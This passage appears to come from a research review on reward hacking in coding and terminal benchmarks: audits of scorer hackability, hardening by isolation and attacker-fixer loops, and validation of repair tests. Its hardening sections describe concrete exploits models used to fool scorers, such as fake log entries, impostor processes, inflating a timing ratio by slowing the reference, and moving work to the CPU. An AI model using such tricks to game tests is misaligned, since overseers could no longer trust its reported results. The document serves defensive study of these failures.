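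BenchJack's exploit worked on nearly all of the 89 tasks. This doesn't conflict with either count, because BenchJack looked for a single flaw in how the benchmark runs its tests, while the other audit tested whether attackers could get past each task without seeing the scorer. According to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), Terminal-Bench 2.1 revised 28 of the 89 tasks after a community review, so these rates may not hold for that version.

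Audits of SWE-bench Verified produced a similar range of results. OpenAI found defects in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it selected, Rajan found between 22% and 58% of another 49 tasks hackable, and BenchJack's exploit worked on almost all 500. These figures shouldn't be added or averaged, because OpenAI mainly counted tasks where correct work fails, while the other two counted tasks where wrong work passes.

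### What a hackability rate must report

Even when auditors agree on what to count, the rate they find depends on how they attack. Zeng and colleagues showed this with 102 unrepaired Terminal-Bench tasks. Three attackers made three attempts at each task under three conditions: no help, a description of publicly known exploits, or permission to read the scorer's code. The table shows the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded.

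| Attacker | No help | Known exploits described | Scorer's code visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.3% | 46.1% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.6% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Without help, the strongest of the three attackers has a rate more than double that of the weakest. When all three can read the scorer, their rates are nearly equal. A rate of 37% could therefore reflect a fairly robust benchmark or a weak attacker, so readers need to know which attacker was used and what it could access.

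The number of attempts matters just as much. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 43.5% of its individual attempts without help but on 68.6% of the tasks, because one success in three is enough to make a task hackable. A reader can't convert one figure into the other. If every attempt on every task had the same chance q of success, the share of tasks hacked in k attempts would be

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

which gives 82% for q = 0.435 and k = 3. The actual share was lower because some tasks were much harder to exploit than others. A policy in training may make hundreds of attempts at a task, so a rate based on three attempts is likely to understate what it could find, at least if it is as capable as the attacker and searches as deliberately.

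Auditors should also report how they confirmed each exploit, because counting every passing attempt would include honest solutions and inflate the rate. In the audit of terminal tasks, a quarter of the passing attempts were honest even though the prompt asked for shortcuts. Zeng and colleagues confirmed the hacks in the table with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the three attackers and so judged its own attacks. Running the result on new inputs, as Rajan did, gives stronger evidence where the task allows it, though a difference in behaviour can still be harmless.

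Claude Opus 5 exploited 87.3% of 102 selected Terminal-Bench tasks in three attempts each, without seeing the scorer, according to GPT-5.6 Sol's judgment of each success. The researchers kept only tasks that a weaker model could solve and for which they had verified solutions, so the rate for the tasks they left out could be higher or lower.

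## Hardening scorers by repeated attack and repair

Blocking one exploit in a scorer often leaves others open. The virtual-display task in SETA, for example, had three unrelated exploits. Recent hardening methods therefore first move the scorer out of the agent's reach, then attack and repair it many times.

### Separating the scorer from the agent

SWE-bench runs its tests in the container where the agent's patch was applied. It first restores the known test files but doesn't remove files the agent added. Wang and colleagues showed that adding one configuration file, which the test software loads automatically, could get almost every task marked as solved. Restoring more files would protect only the ones the designer thought of.

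Separation instead runs the scorer in a fresh workspace that the agent has never touched, and a program copies in only the outputs the task calls for. In the second-largest-number task, that means only the file containing the function. The agent could still rewrite the tests or replace the Python interpreter in its own workspace, but those changes would never reach the scorer.

Zeng and colleagues automated this for existing tasks in four steps.

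1. A program runs the reference solution in a throwaway container and records which files change.
2. From these changes and the files the tests read, it draws up a list of outputs, leaving out temporary files and installed packages.
3. It builds a second container from the original image, adds the scorer, and copies in only the listed outputs.
4. A model with access to the reference solution attempts the task, to check that it can still be solved.

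The first list is deliberately broad and usually includes the whole working directory, so that a solution with extra files still works. Later repairs can shorten it.

Separation stops most exploits that depend on a shared workspace. Zeng and colleagues gave attackers descriptions of eight published exploits for Terminal-Bench. All eight hijack something the test script relies on, such as the command shell or the package installer. With these descriptions, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 95.4% of its attempts on the original tasks and in 18.3% after separation. When it could read the scorer's source code instead, separation reduced its success rate only from 99.3% to 96.1%.

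One reason is that the copied files can contain an exploit. In a task to repair astropy, copying the whole project also copied the agent's versions of the tests, so the scorer ran them even though it was in a fresh container.

Another reason is that many scorers have to run the agent's program. KernelBench can't measure a kernel's speed without running it, so the submitted code can interfere with the measurement even in a fresh container. For these tasks, Zeng and colleagues also moved the timing into a separate process.

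Separation also can't help when the checks are weak. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) built 32 programming tasks with an isolated scorer and protected tests, but only two or three test cases each. Further isolation repaired none of them. In one task, the correct answer to both public tests was 1, and the policy learned to return 1 for every input that is one less than a power of two. That answer is wrong for 15, but isolation couldn't prevent it because the program touched no protected file.

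Fixed protections can still greatly reduce exploits. In Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a set of them cut the exploit rate of tool-using agents from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after). Stronger boundaries around the scorer gave the largest single reduction, followed by restricted file access. But because the exploit rate was only 6.5% to begin with, the result doesn't show how well the same protections would work against an attacker that succeeds most of the time.

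### The hacker-fixer loop

In June 2026, Zhong and colleagues published a method for finding and repairing a scorer's remaining flaws. In their hacker-fixer loop, one language model attacks the scorer, a second repairs it, and a solver checks that honest work still passes. Zeng and colleagues published a version in October that starts from a separated scorer and adds further checks.

1. The attacker gets up to three attempts to earn the full reward without doing the task. It can read the scorer's source and the list of copied files but can't change either. A judge reads each rewarded attempt and sets it aside if the attacker actually did the task.
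2. The fixer studies the exploit and proposes a repair. It may change the scorer, the agent's workspace or the list of copied files, but not the instruction.
3. A reviewer, also a model, compares the task before and after the repair. It blocks repairs that weaken a check, hide the tests or change what counts as finished.
4. A program replays a collection of known good solutions, all of which must still pass.
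5. A solver attempts the task from the original instruction, without the reference solution or the scorer's source, and must pass.
6. If the repair survives steps 3 to 5, it becomes the current version, and the solver's new solution joins the collection. Otherwise the fixer receives the reason for the rejection and tries again, up to a fixed limit.
7. The attacker starts again on the current version. The loop ends after 15 rounds, or earlier if all three attempts fail against a repaired version that no earlier attempt has beaten.

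The replay and the fresh attempt catch different mistakes. In one task, the agent had to write a command-line image classifier. The fixer shortened the list of files copied into the scorer's workspace, and all 11 stored solutions still passed. The solver then wrote a correct program that used a file that wasn't on the list, so the program failed and the loop rejected the repair. The fixer added the file to the list and kept its other changes, and the second version passed.

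A SETA task shows how attacks change as repairs accumulate. The agent must fix a program that shuts down its worker processes, giving each one time to finish and then stopping any that don't respond. The attacker first wrote false log entries to show the workers had shut down. The fixer made the scorer monitor the processes directly, so the attacker's program rewrote the unresponsive worker to exit when asked. When the scorer began checking that this worker kept running until the deadline, the attacker launched impostor processes under the expected names. A third repair checked how the workers behaved, and the attacker generated scripts that imitated that behaviour. The fourth repair ran the submitted program under a restricted account that couldn't alter the real workers, and the next three attacks failed.

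Claude Opus 5 then attacked this task while able to read the scorer's source code. It had succeeded in all three attempts after separation, but failed in all three after the attack-and-repair loop.

### Why the attacker sees the source

Giving the attacker the scorer's source code is meant to make up for the attacker's limits, even though a policy in training normally can't read that code. A weak model that reads the code can find a flaw that a stronger model might later find by guessing, and repairing that flaw can stop both models.

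One KernelBench task asks for a faster version of a pooling operation. The scorer calculates

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{\text{running time of the reference}}{\text{running time of the submission}}$$

so an attacker can raise the score by making the reference slower. An attacker that had read the source did this and got a reported speed-up of 93,862. Nothing about the idea requires the source, but none of 49 attempts without it used this trick. Zhong and colleagues found it twice in the loop.

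Hardening produces much weaker scorers when the loop's attacker can't see the source. On Terminal-Bench, Zeng and colleagues found that Opus 5 without hints succeeded in 25.8% of its attempts to exploit scorers hardened with a blind attacker, compared with 12.1% when the loop's attacker had seen the source. The blind loop hardly improved the scorers after its second round because its attacker had stopped finding new exploits.

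Giving the attacker the scorer's source code can also lead to repairs of flaws that no real policy would find. Zhong and colleagues told their attacker to ignore exploits that would be almost impossible to discover without the code. They also withdrew access after the eighth of ten rounds so that the last two would test the scorer under realistic conditions.

### Sharing repairs across tasks

The KernelBench tasks that Zhong and colleagues used all share one scorer, so an exploit of the timer works on every task. If each task had its own fixer, 100 fixers would each have to find the same repair.

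To avoid this, the researchers gave the fixers a shared defence pool, a code repository where each fixer can add repairs that aren't specific to its own task. When the pool has new repairs, a task skips its next attack while its fixer adopts them. A task can't skip two attacks in a row, so the search for exploits continues on every task.

Over 14 rounds, fixers on 45 tasks added 171 changes to the pool. All the defences in the scorer for task 001, matrix multiplication, came from 13 other tasks. They included separate processes for the reference and the submission, a better-protected timer, and random inputs that a kernel couldn't predict.

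For the evaluation, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 133 attacks based on 15 published exploit strategies and another 49 without hints. The loop used instances of the weaker Gemini 3 Flash. The success rate for known exploits fell from 62% to 0%, but not because of the loop alone.

| Scorer for task 001 | Known exploits that succeed | Unhinted attacks that succeed | Honest kernels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
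| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Round 5, as the loop left it | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 5, after relaxing two rules | 41% | 61% | 98% |
| Final, as the loop left it | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Final, after relaxing two rules | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The final scorer rejected every honest kernel as well as every attack. To save time, Zhong and colleagues had checked each repair on KernelBench only against the reference solution. The reference never calls the standard PyTorch function for loading custom GPU code, so a repair that blocked that function still passed the check. After the loop, they showed the fixer an honest kernel that failed and asked for the smallest change that would let the kernel pass. Relaxing two rules restored the acceptance rate without letting any of the attacks through.

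An attack success rate means little without the acceptance rate for honest work. The round 5 scorer appeared almost secure because it rejected everything. Once it accepted honest kernels again, most of the unhinted attacks succeeded too.

The final scorer's 0% is a strong result against these attacks, but Gemini wrote the attack kernels once and the researchers ran the same ones against every version of the scorer. They argue that an attacker with no feedback would have written the same kernels anyway. A policy in training does get feedback, because it can learn from each reward whether an attempt worked. Even for new attacks written without feedback, no successes in 49 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

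The pool saved repeated work more than it improved the result. Without the pool, task 001's own loop reached 2% on known exploits and 0% on unhinted attacks, as long as the attacker could read the source. But that loop hardened only one task, while the pool combined searches from a hundred tasks.

### When every task has its own tests

Zhong and colleagues ran the loop on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, again with Gemini 3 Flash, and the results were weaker than on KernelBench. Terminal-Bench tasks share some setup code, but each has its own tests. A fixer can reuse a protected test launcher across tasks, but not a check on whether a particular database was restored correctly.

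| Attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro that pass | Original | Hardened |
|---|---|---|
| Known exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Attacks without hints | 39.2% | 16.7% |
| Honest attempts | 76.1% | 65.2% |

The known exploits were the eight that hijack parts of the test setup. This version of the loop ran the agent and the tests in the same container, so a process the agent left running could still replace the test script when the script appeared. That exploit succeeded in 87.3% of attempts before hardening and 72.9% after. On 92% of the tasks, at least one of the eight exploits still worked after hardening.

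Zeng and colleagues later ran their loop without separation, and Opus 5 still succeeded with known exploits in 82.0% of attempts, compared with 5.2% with separation. This suggests that repairing hijacked programs one by one works much less well than running the tests elsewhere.

Honest attempts also became less likely to pass. In a task about debugging logistic regression, the fixer added a test that compared the program's gradients with a reference. This stopped attackers from faking convergence, but it rejected honest programs that added regularization, a common way to limit overfitting. Zhong and colleagues found that sharing repairs contributed to this drop. Honest attempts passed 64.8% of the time with the shared pool and 72.6% without it, compared with 79.2% on the original tasks when they combined the data from all their runs. On tasks with different tests, the pool reduced successful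 attacks but made the scoring of honest work somewhat less accurate.

Some tasks can't be repaired by changing the scorer. In one, the agent must erase a file by overwriting it several times. Inside the container, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion, so the scorer can't check whether the agent overwrote the file.

### A weaker model hardening against stronger ones

Zeng and colleagues hardened 102 Terminal-Bench tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, which is weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol. New instances of Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then attacked each version of each task three times. The table gives the share of Opus 5's attacks that succeeded, not the share of tasks exploited.

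| Opus 5 | Original | After separation | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacks with known exploits described | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacks with the scorer's source visible | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempts | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Separation accounted for most of the improvement against known exploits and more than half of it against unhinted attacks. The attack-and-repair loop accounted for nearly all the improvement against an attacker that can read the source. Opus 5 with the source could still exploit 71.6% of the tasks at least once in three attempts.

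The other two attackers followed a similar pattern. Without hints, Sol's success rate fell from 43.5% to 7.8% and Gemini's from 23.2% to 8.2%.

Most of the gains came early. With the source visible, Opus 5's rate fell by 19 points in the first two rounds and by only 4 in the last five. Its unhinted rate was already 13.1% after five rounds and 12.1% at the end. More rounds with the same model would probably help a little, but these results give no reason to expect the rate to reach zero.

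The researchers also hardened 155 SETA tasks with Luna and 53 KernelBench tasks with GPT-5.6 Terra. For KernelBench, attackers and fixers shared notes about exploits and repairs, including failed repairs.

| Opus 5, original to hardened | Attacks without hints | Attacks with source visible | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 69.9% to 12.1% | 99.3% to 63.1% | 93.1% to 91.2% |
| KernelBench | 93.1% to 0.0% | 98.1% to 81.1% | 98.7% to 98.1% |
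| SETA | 90.1% to 35.1% | 98.9% to 74.2% | 95.3% to 90.3% |

KernelBench has both the best and the worst result in the table. Its shared scorer was again easy to harden against attackers that couldn't see the source. But when they could, attacks succeeded more often than on the other two collections, probably because the scorer has to run the submitted code. In one task, the attacker returned correct results during the scorer's correctness check, then wrong results that took less computation during timing. The fixer made the scorer check the timed results as well, so the attacker calculated the answer once and stored it. After the fixer introduced new inputs for every run, the loop's attacker found no more exploits. Opus 5 then beat the final version by moving the work to the CPU, where the GPU timer didn't count it.

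### The cost to honest work

On Terminal-Bench, hardening changed the pass rate for honest attempts by at most about two points for any of the three models, much less than the 11-point loss in the earlier study. The losses on SETA were larger, at 5 points for Opus 5 and 8 for Gemini.

Much of this is due to the checks on each repair. When Zeng and colleagues removed all of them, only 71.2% of Opus 5's honest attempts passed, and most of the loss appeared within two rounds. The attack success rate with the source visible also fell, from 63.1% to 57.5%. A developer who looked only at attack success would have preferred this version, although it rejected many correct solutions.

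The small loss on Terminal-Bench may not carry over to tasks that no available model can solve, which are often the tasks a developer most wants to train on. On those tasks, the loop would have no working solver and few or no solutions to replay.

The computing cost is modest. Zeng and colleagues estimate it at $1.45 per task for Terminal-Bench, $1.65 for SETA and $4.42 for KernelBench, though these figures leave out some of the judge and review calls.

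### One round of repair or many

Collecting many attacks first and repairing the scorer once takes less compute than repeated rounds of attack and repair. Zeng and colleagues gathered up to 15 successful attacks on each separated task and gave them all to the fixer. They tried this with and without the checks on repairs.

| Method | Attacks without hints | Attacks with source visible | Honest attempts |
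|---|---|---|---|
| Separation only | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| One repair, with checks | 24.5% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| One repair, without checks | 18.6% | 72.5% | 83.0% |
| Repeated rounds, with checks | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

The paper's text compares the loop's 63.1% with the 72.5% for a single repair, but that repair skipped the checks and lost 10 points on honest work. A single repair with the checks left the rate at 83.3%, so repeated rounds lower the rate by about 20 points more than one repair does, with a similar loss on honest work.

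Higher spending accounts for some of this advantage. The loop cost about six times as much as the single repairs, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the whole difference to repetition. However, attacking a repaired scorer can reveal flaws that earlier attacks did not, because the repair may introduce new flaws or make existing ones the easiest to exploit.

In the astropy task, for example, both methods added new tests under the scorer's control. The single repair left those tests dependent on a comparison function from NumPy, a numerical library, that submitted code could replace. In the loop, the attacker replaced that function and then overwrote the fixer's substitute for it. The fixer then wrote the comparisons directly into the tests. With the source visible, Opus 5 beat the single repair in all three attempts and the loop's version in none.

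Wang and colleagues reached a similar result by alternating BenchJack's attacks with repairs. They chose four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, and the share of hackable tasks fell from nearly 100% to below 10%. Within three rounds, BenchJack found no remaining hackable tasks in two of them, WebArena and OSWorld.

### Whether hardening prepares for future models

Zeng and colleagues propose using today's models to prepare scorers for future ones, but their results support this only for small advances in capability. Luna and Sol belong to the same family, and the other attackers are at most about one generation ahead of the models in the loop. An attacker further ahead could find kinds of exploits that the loop's attacker never would.

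The attacks with visible source give a rough idea of what a larger gap might do. The method gives a weak attacker the source on the assumption that reading it can stand in for greater ability. If so, a much more capable attacker without the source might succeed about as often as Opus 5 did with it, in 63.1% of attempts. This is only an analogy, since some details in the source can't be guessed, but it suggests treating the 12.1% as a result for current models rather than a forecast.

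Zhong and colleagues point out that the gap may not matter much if developers update the attacker along with the policy. Models of the same generation have similar training and abilities, so an attacker is likely to find the exploits that a policy of its own generation would find. The loop is therefore better suited to regular maintenance than to a single hardening years in advance.

The success rates also depend on the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. If it misclassified a subtle exploit as honest work, the attack counted as a failure. Hardening removes crude exploits first, so the remaining ones may be harder to recognize, and the measured improvement could be too large. In Zhong and colleagues' Terminal-Bench results, the success rate of unhinted attacks fell with or without a judge, from 31.5% to 12.7% with one and from 39.2% to 16.7% without. Neither comparison shows how many exploits the judge missed.

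A prompted attack also differs from training because the attacker tries to cheat from the start, while a policy may never try. But the policy attempts each task many more times. Suppose 1% of a policy's rollouts on a task contain an exploit that the hardened scorer accepts. Three test attempts with the same 1% success rate would all fail 97% of the time, but 300 rollouts would include at least one exploit 95% of the time. Of the 295 tasks that Opus 5 could originally exploit without hints, 201 withstood three attempts after hardening. That is progress, but three failed attacks are weak evidence that any one of those 201 tasks is safe to train on.

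### Hardening before and during training

Zeng and colleagues left tests in reinforcement learning to future work, but Lu and colleagues at Tencent ran such a test with a different repair method. They built 256 programming tasks, 32 for each of eight kinds of flaw, such as tests the model could edit or answers it could read. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on a mixture of honest and hacking examples, then trained it with GRPO for 160 steps.

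In some runs, a 32-billion-parameter model repaired the tasks once before training. In others, the model repaired a task whenever a rollout exploited that task during training. Both methods were run with and without copying repairs to similar tasks. The last column shows the share of 120 held-out tasks that the trained policy solved honestly at least once in eight attempts.

| Repairs | Tasks repaired | Hacks during training | Held-out tasks solved |
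|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 256 | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Before training, each task separately | 9 | 37.2% | 20.8% |
| Before training, with sharing | 192 | 0.05% | 41.7% |
| During training, each task separately | 81 | 0.30% | 44.2% |
| During training, with sharing | 256 | 0.06% | 46.7% |

Separate repairs before training failed because the untrained policy revealed so few exploits. Sharing the repairs prevented almost all hacking, even though a quarter of the tasks remained flawed. Lu and colleagues suggest that the flawed tasks were too few for the exploits to spread within 160 steps. The policy solved slightly more held-out tasks when repairs were made during training, but the confidence intervals overlap widely and each method had only one run.

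The experiment favours sharing, because the researchers gave 32 tasks the same flaw by design. It also doesn't test the hacker-fixer loop, whose attacker searches deliberately and reads the source. Such a loop might have repaired far more than nine tasks before training. The policy was small and submitted each solution in a single turn, so results on long agent tasks could differ.

For the 32 tasks with too few tests, the repair model wrote new test cases during training, and the hacking rate fell from 22.3% to 2.1%. Model-written tests can also contain errors.

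Not every weak scorer needs this much attention. In the MBPP experiment, stricter tests removed the inflated reward but barely improved the policy. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* checked 16 programs per problem before training, and the resulting ranking of problems was similar to their ranking by false positives later rewarded, with a rank correlation of 0.80. A developer could use such a check to decide which problems' tests to harden first.

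Waiting to make repairs until a policy has learned to hack is riskier. Lu and colleagues also began repairs with a policy that was already hacking in 88.3% of its training attempts. Within two steps, the rate on the training tasks fell to zero. But after 80 steps of training on repaired tasks, the policy still hacked in 85.7% of its attempts on unrepaired held-out tasks.

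## Checking that a repaired scorer is correct

A repaired scorer can still accept the exploit, or it can start rejecting correct work. Detecting either mistake requires running the new scorer on solutions whose quality is already known. The hacker-fixer loop does this by replaying known good solutions after every repair. In other pipelines, one language model writes a new test and another judges whether it would stop the exploit, without running the test.

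### Two conditions for a repair test

A repair test is a test that a developer adds to stop a known exploit. Rajan counts one as valid only if it meets two conditions:

1. The reference solution passes the test.
2. The exploit fails the test.

In the second-largest-number task, suppose the exploit sorts the list and returns the second-to-last entry. A test that expects 1 for the list [3, 3, 1] meets both conditions, because the reference solution returns 1 and the exploit returns 3. A test that expects 6 for [8, 2, 6] does not block the exploit, because both programs return 6. If the test's author overlooks the word "distinct" and expects 3 for [3, 3, 1], the test rejects the reference solution and accepts the exploit.

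Language models make similar mistakes on real projects. Django has an "escape" function that replaces special characters with HTML codes. One machine-written repair test checked that the function turned the codes back into characters, so the gold patch failed the test. A judge had ruled that this test blocked the exploit.

Rajan examined six such tests, two of which targeted supposed exploits that were really copies of the gold patch. No test can pass on the gold patch and fail on a copy of it, so auditors need to confirm that an exploit is real before anyone writes a test against it.

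### How often machine-written repairs fail

Rajan tried to repair 11 SWE-bench Verified tasks from the earlier audit. Eight were hackable, and three were false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote tests to block each exploit, and a judge decided whether each test would succeed. In three of the four runs, a gate first ran each test on the gold patch and discarded any that failed. To check the judge, Rajan then ran every judged test on both the gold patch and the exploit.

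In the main run with the gate, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result (61.9%) failed on the gold patch. The judge was also unreliable. Over the four runs, it returned 92 verdicts that a test blocked its exploit. Execution could check 61 of them, and 30 were wrong.

| Runs | Verdicts decided by execution | Correct | Test rejects the gold patch | Test blocks nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the gate | 19 | 5 | 14 | 0 |
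| With the gate | 42 | 26 | 0 | 16 |
| All | 61 | 31 | 14 | 16 |

The gate removed every test that rejected the gold patch, but 38% of the remaining verdicts were wrong because the exploit passed too. Running each test on the exploit would have caught all these errors.

Running the tests couldn't settle the other 31 verdicts, because the test didn't fit into the project's test file, the test crashed, or the exploit's patch didn't apply. Of these, 18 came from runs with the gate and involved tests that the gate had skipped or that had crashed. The gate let these through to the judge. Rajan recommends treating a skipped or crashed check as a failure.

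A task counts as repaired only if some valid test blocks each of its known exploits. In the run without the gate, the judge's verdicts implied that seven of the eight hackable tasks were repaired, but execution confirmed only one. The first version of Rajan's paper relied on the judge and reported nine of eleven tasks repaired. Eight tasks are too few to estimate a general failure rate, and the test writer and the judge came from the same model family, but the gap between one and seven is large.

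### Errors in the checking code

The code that runs the checks can have bugs too. Rajan found two in the repair pipeline, and neither had raised an error.

One bug caused the tests to target the wrong exploits. The pipeline looked up each exploit by its position in a results file, but a later run had overwritten that file. As a result, 19 of the 20 exploits given to the test writer in the runs with the gate were not the ones Rajan had verified. Execution confirmed two repaired tasks in the main run with the gate and one without the gate, but this bug makes the two figures hard to compare.

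The other bug was in a script that applied patches before running the tests. When part of a patch didn't fit, the script dropped that part and ran the tests anyway. A partly applied exploit may fail a test only because it is broken, which makes a useless test look effective. None of the 25 verified exploit patches applied cleanly with the strict form of the command. The corrected script stops with an error unless the whole patch applies, and all the results above come from that version.

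Rajan later looked for valid repair tests for 324 wrong repairs in the data used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B. For 290 of them, a model wrote a test that passed on the gold patch and failed on the wrong repair when both ran in the task's container. For the other 34, no test met both conditions. This result is consistent with the figure of one repair in seven, which measures how often a judge's claim was true, while the 290 counts only tests that met both conditions. Models alone decided that the 324 repairs were wrong, so a few of the new tests may block acceptable work.

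### Why passing the reference solution is not enough

A test can meet both conditions and still be unfair. One example is the earlier test that requires an error for a one-number list, a case the instruction never mentions. If the reference solution raises that error and the exploit returns nothing, the test meets both conditions but also rejects correct programs that return nothing.

In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for unfair tests in three public collections of software repair tasks. They started with 17,861 tasks whose tests rejected the original code and accepted the gold patch. For each task, a language model wrote plausible but wrong patches and correct patches that differed from the gold patch, then scored them with the tests that would supply the reward. It judged the tests too loose for 30.0% of the tasks and too restrictive for 17.6%.

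In one of the restrictive tasks, a command's help text left out an option. The model's patch added the option to the printed text but still got a reward of 0, because the test also required the function that prints the text to return it as a string. That requirement was not in the issue.

Two audits of DeepSWE show that the share of passing attempts judged wrong depends heavily on which differences count as errors. *TestJack* (2026) describes a tool that writes new tests from a task's requirements for each passing attempt, keeps the tests that the reference solution passes, and reviews each failure again. The tool rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing attempts (34.4%) across five benchmarks. According to Rajan, it rejected 43.5% on DeepSWE alone. Rajan's own audit confirmed only 0.9% of passing patches as wrong.

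The two audits covered different attempts and models, but Rajan's intermediate results suggest another reason for the gap. Of the 1,344 patches in that audit, 542 (40%) behaved differently from the reference solution on a stated requirement. Two model reviewers agreed that 47 of these were wrong, and a stricter review confirmed 12, judged 20 harmless and left 15 undecided. The gap may therefore come less from what the patches do than from which differences each audit counted as errors. If most of the differences are harmless, a reward based on tests that reject them would penalize correct work.

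Rajan cites a finding from *SWEPatchTest* (2026) that only 9.21% of machine-written test suites accept the correct patches and reject the incorrect ones. *SWEPatchTest* also warns that machine-written tests may check behaviour that the official tests don't cover, so a suite may sometimes be right to reject a patch labelled correct.

### Using several good solutions

Replaying several known good solutions makes a developer more likely to notice an unfair test. Suppose a new test rejects 10% of all correct solutions. If the replayed solutions are chosen independently, the chance that at least one exposes the problem is 10% with one solution, 57% with eight and 88% with twenty. Twenty programs from one model that all take the same approach are not independent, and may reveal little more than one would. In the KernelBench experiment, only the reference solution was replayed, and the final scorer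 rejected every honest kernel.

When a good solution fails, the test or the instruction may be at fault. Liu and colleagues had their model check three things in order: whether the gold patch fixes the issue, whether the tests check what was requested in the issue, and whether the issue states everything the tests require. The model rewrote the issue only if the first two checks passed. In a different order, it might have added an unfair test's requirements to the issue, so that solving it meant reproducing the gold patch rather than just fixing the bug.

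Blocking one exploit is also weak evidence that a scorer will block similar ones. For 40 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific work, Rajan tested the scorers on 780 damaged copies of the reference solutions' outputs. Five of the 40 scorers accepted clearly wrong outputs. Rajan repaired four so that they rejected every damaged copy tested and still accepted the reference output. The fifth accepted a map of magnetic susceptibility with every value multiplied by 1.34. To repair it, a specialist must decide how far a legitimate method's results may differ from the true values.

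### SWE-Bench Pro V2

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe one of the largest benchmark repairs so far. They began with SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks, repaired 391, discarded 89 and released the remaining 642.

Language models audited the tasks for defects in two ways. One audit compared each instruction with the tests and the gold patch, without running anything. The other ran four agent setups on every task and asked a judge whether each failure was the agent's fault or the task's. The two audits flagged 200 tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the flags. In a final review, another 340 tasks received specific changes, most of them to the files that run and read the tests.

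| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty scorer or workspace | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something unstated | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction reveals the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Insufficient tests | 1 | 33 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

In one task, an agent had to list the applications installed on a Mac. The instruction was to use the folder name when an application's name was unreadable, so agents reported "Sample.app". The hidden test required "Sample", because the gold patch removed the ".app" ending. No agent setup had solved the original task. After the maintainers added the missing rule to the instruction, all five systems in a later comparison solved it.

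The maintainers corrected the instructions rather than weakening tests to match them. When an engineer corrected an instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch wrote a solution from the new text alone. The correction went into the release only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This checks whether the instruction contains enough information and also provides a correct solution, written independently of the gold patch, for checking the scorer.

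Every task in the finished benchmark also passed a check that the gold patch passes and an empty patch fails. But an empty patch is about the easiest wrong answer to reject. Rajan still found exploits for 23 of 100 sampled tasks, using one attack limited to the information the agent gets and another with access to the tests. In one of these 23 tasks, a security option was supposed to reject untrusted arguments, but the passing patch rejected only the two arguments in the tests. For another 35 tasks, an attack passed but Rajan couldn't determine whether the patch was wrong.

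The repair process explains much of this. One audit never ran any code, and the other covered only failed attempts, so neither was likely to reveal a wrong patch that passes. The engineers also wrote almost no new tests. They discarded most of the tasks they knew had insufficient tests, but the tests for the remaining tasks stayed nearly as permissive as before. Rajan later produced a valid repair test for each of the 23 hackable tasks.

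### Terminal-Bench 2.1

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 repaired 28 of its 89 tasks to create version 2.1. One agent collected bug reports and records of past attempts, a second suggested what was wrong and how to fix it, and a third challenged that proposal and reran the reference solution. The maintainers decided which repairs to accept.

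Of the 28 tasks, 57% had a mismatch between the instruction and the tests, and 29% gave the agent or the scorer too little time, memory or disk space. Some tasks had more than one defect. 43% had broken since the benchmark's release because a software package, website or online service had changed. A scorer that was correct when its designers checked it can therefore become wrong without anyone editing it. Auditing models often disagreed about which tasks had broken in this way, but rerunning the reference solution caught every known case.

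The auditing agents helped find tasks that might need repair but couldn't replace the maintainers. In a test without web access, they flagged 20 of the 28 tasks that needed repair, as well as 15 that the maintainers left alone.

Many of the repairs let valid solutions pass that the old tests had rejected. On five tasks, this raised the pass rate from at most 15% to over 50%. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on the old and repaired versions. Some scores changed by as much as 12 percentage points, but the order of the agents stayed almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958. The old version therefore ranked agents fairly well, but as a training reward it would have penalized valid solutions on those five tasks.

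Some wrong solutions still pass in version 2.1. Rajan reconstructed 142 passing attempts from the Terminal-Bench 2 leaderboard, mostly on tasks whose tests check few of the stated requirements, and found four wrong ones on two tasks, neither of which version 2.1 fixed. In one, a program for drawing random samples gave wrong results for skewed distributions, but the scorer tested only the standard normal distribution.

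### Do stronger tests train better models?

In the MBPP experiment, stricter tests improved the trained model by only 0.20 points on new problems. Two other experiments found larger gains.

*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) built tests for 26,600 programming contest problems. GPT-4o wrote programs that generate test inputs, including inputs designed to make slow or careless solutions fail. To get the expected outputs, the researchers ran up to eight human-written reference solutions on every input. They required two of the solutions to agree on more than 90% of the inputs, which guards against an error in a single solution.

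The new tests identified correct programs more accurately than those in TACO, an existing dataset. Of the programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B that passed the new tests, 79% were correct, compared with 61% for TACO's tests. The new tests also accepted 92% of the correct programs, compared with 79% for TACO's.

He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on about 5,000 problems, once with each set of tests, and evaluated the resulting models on 105 new problems.

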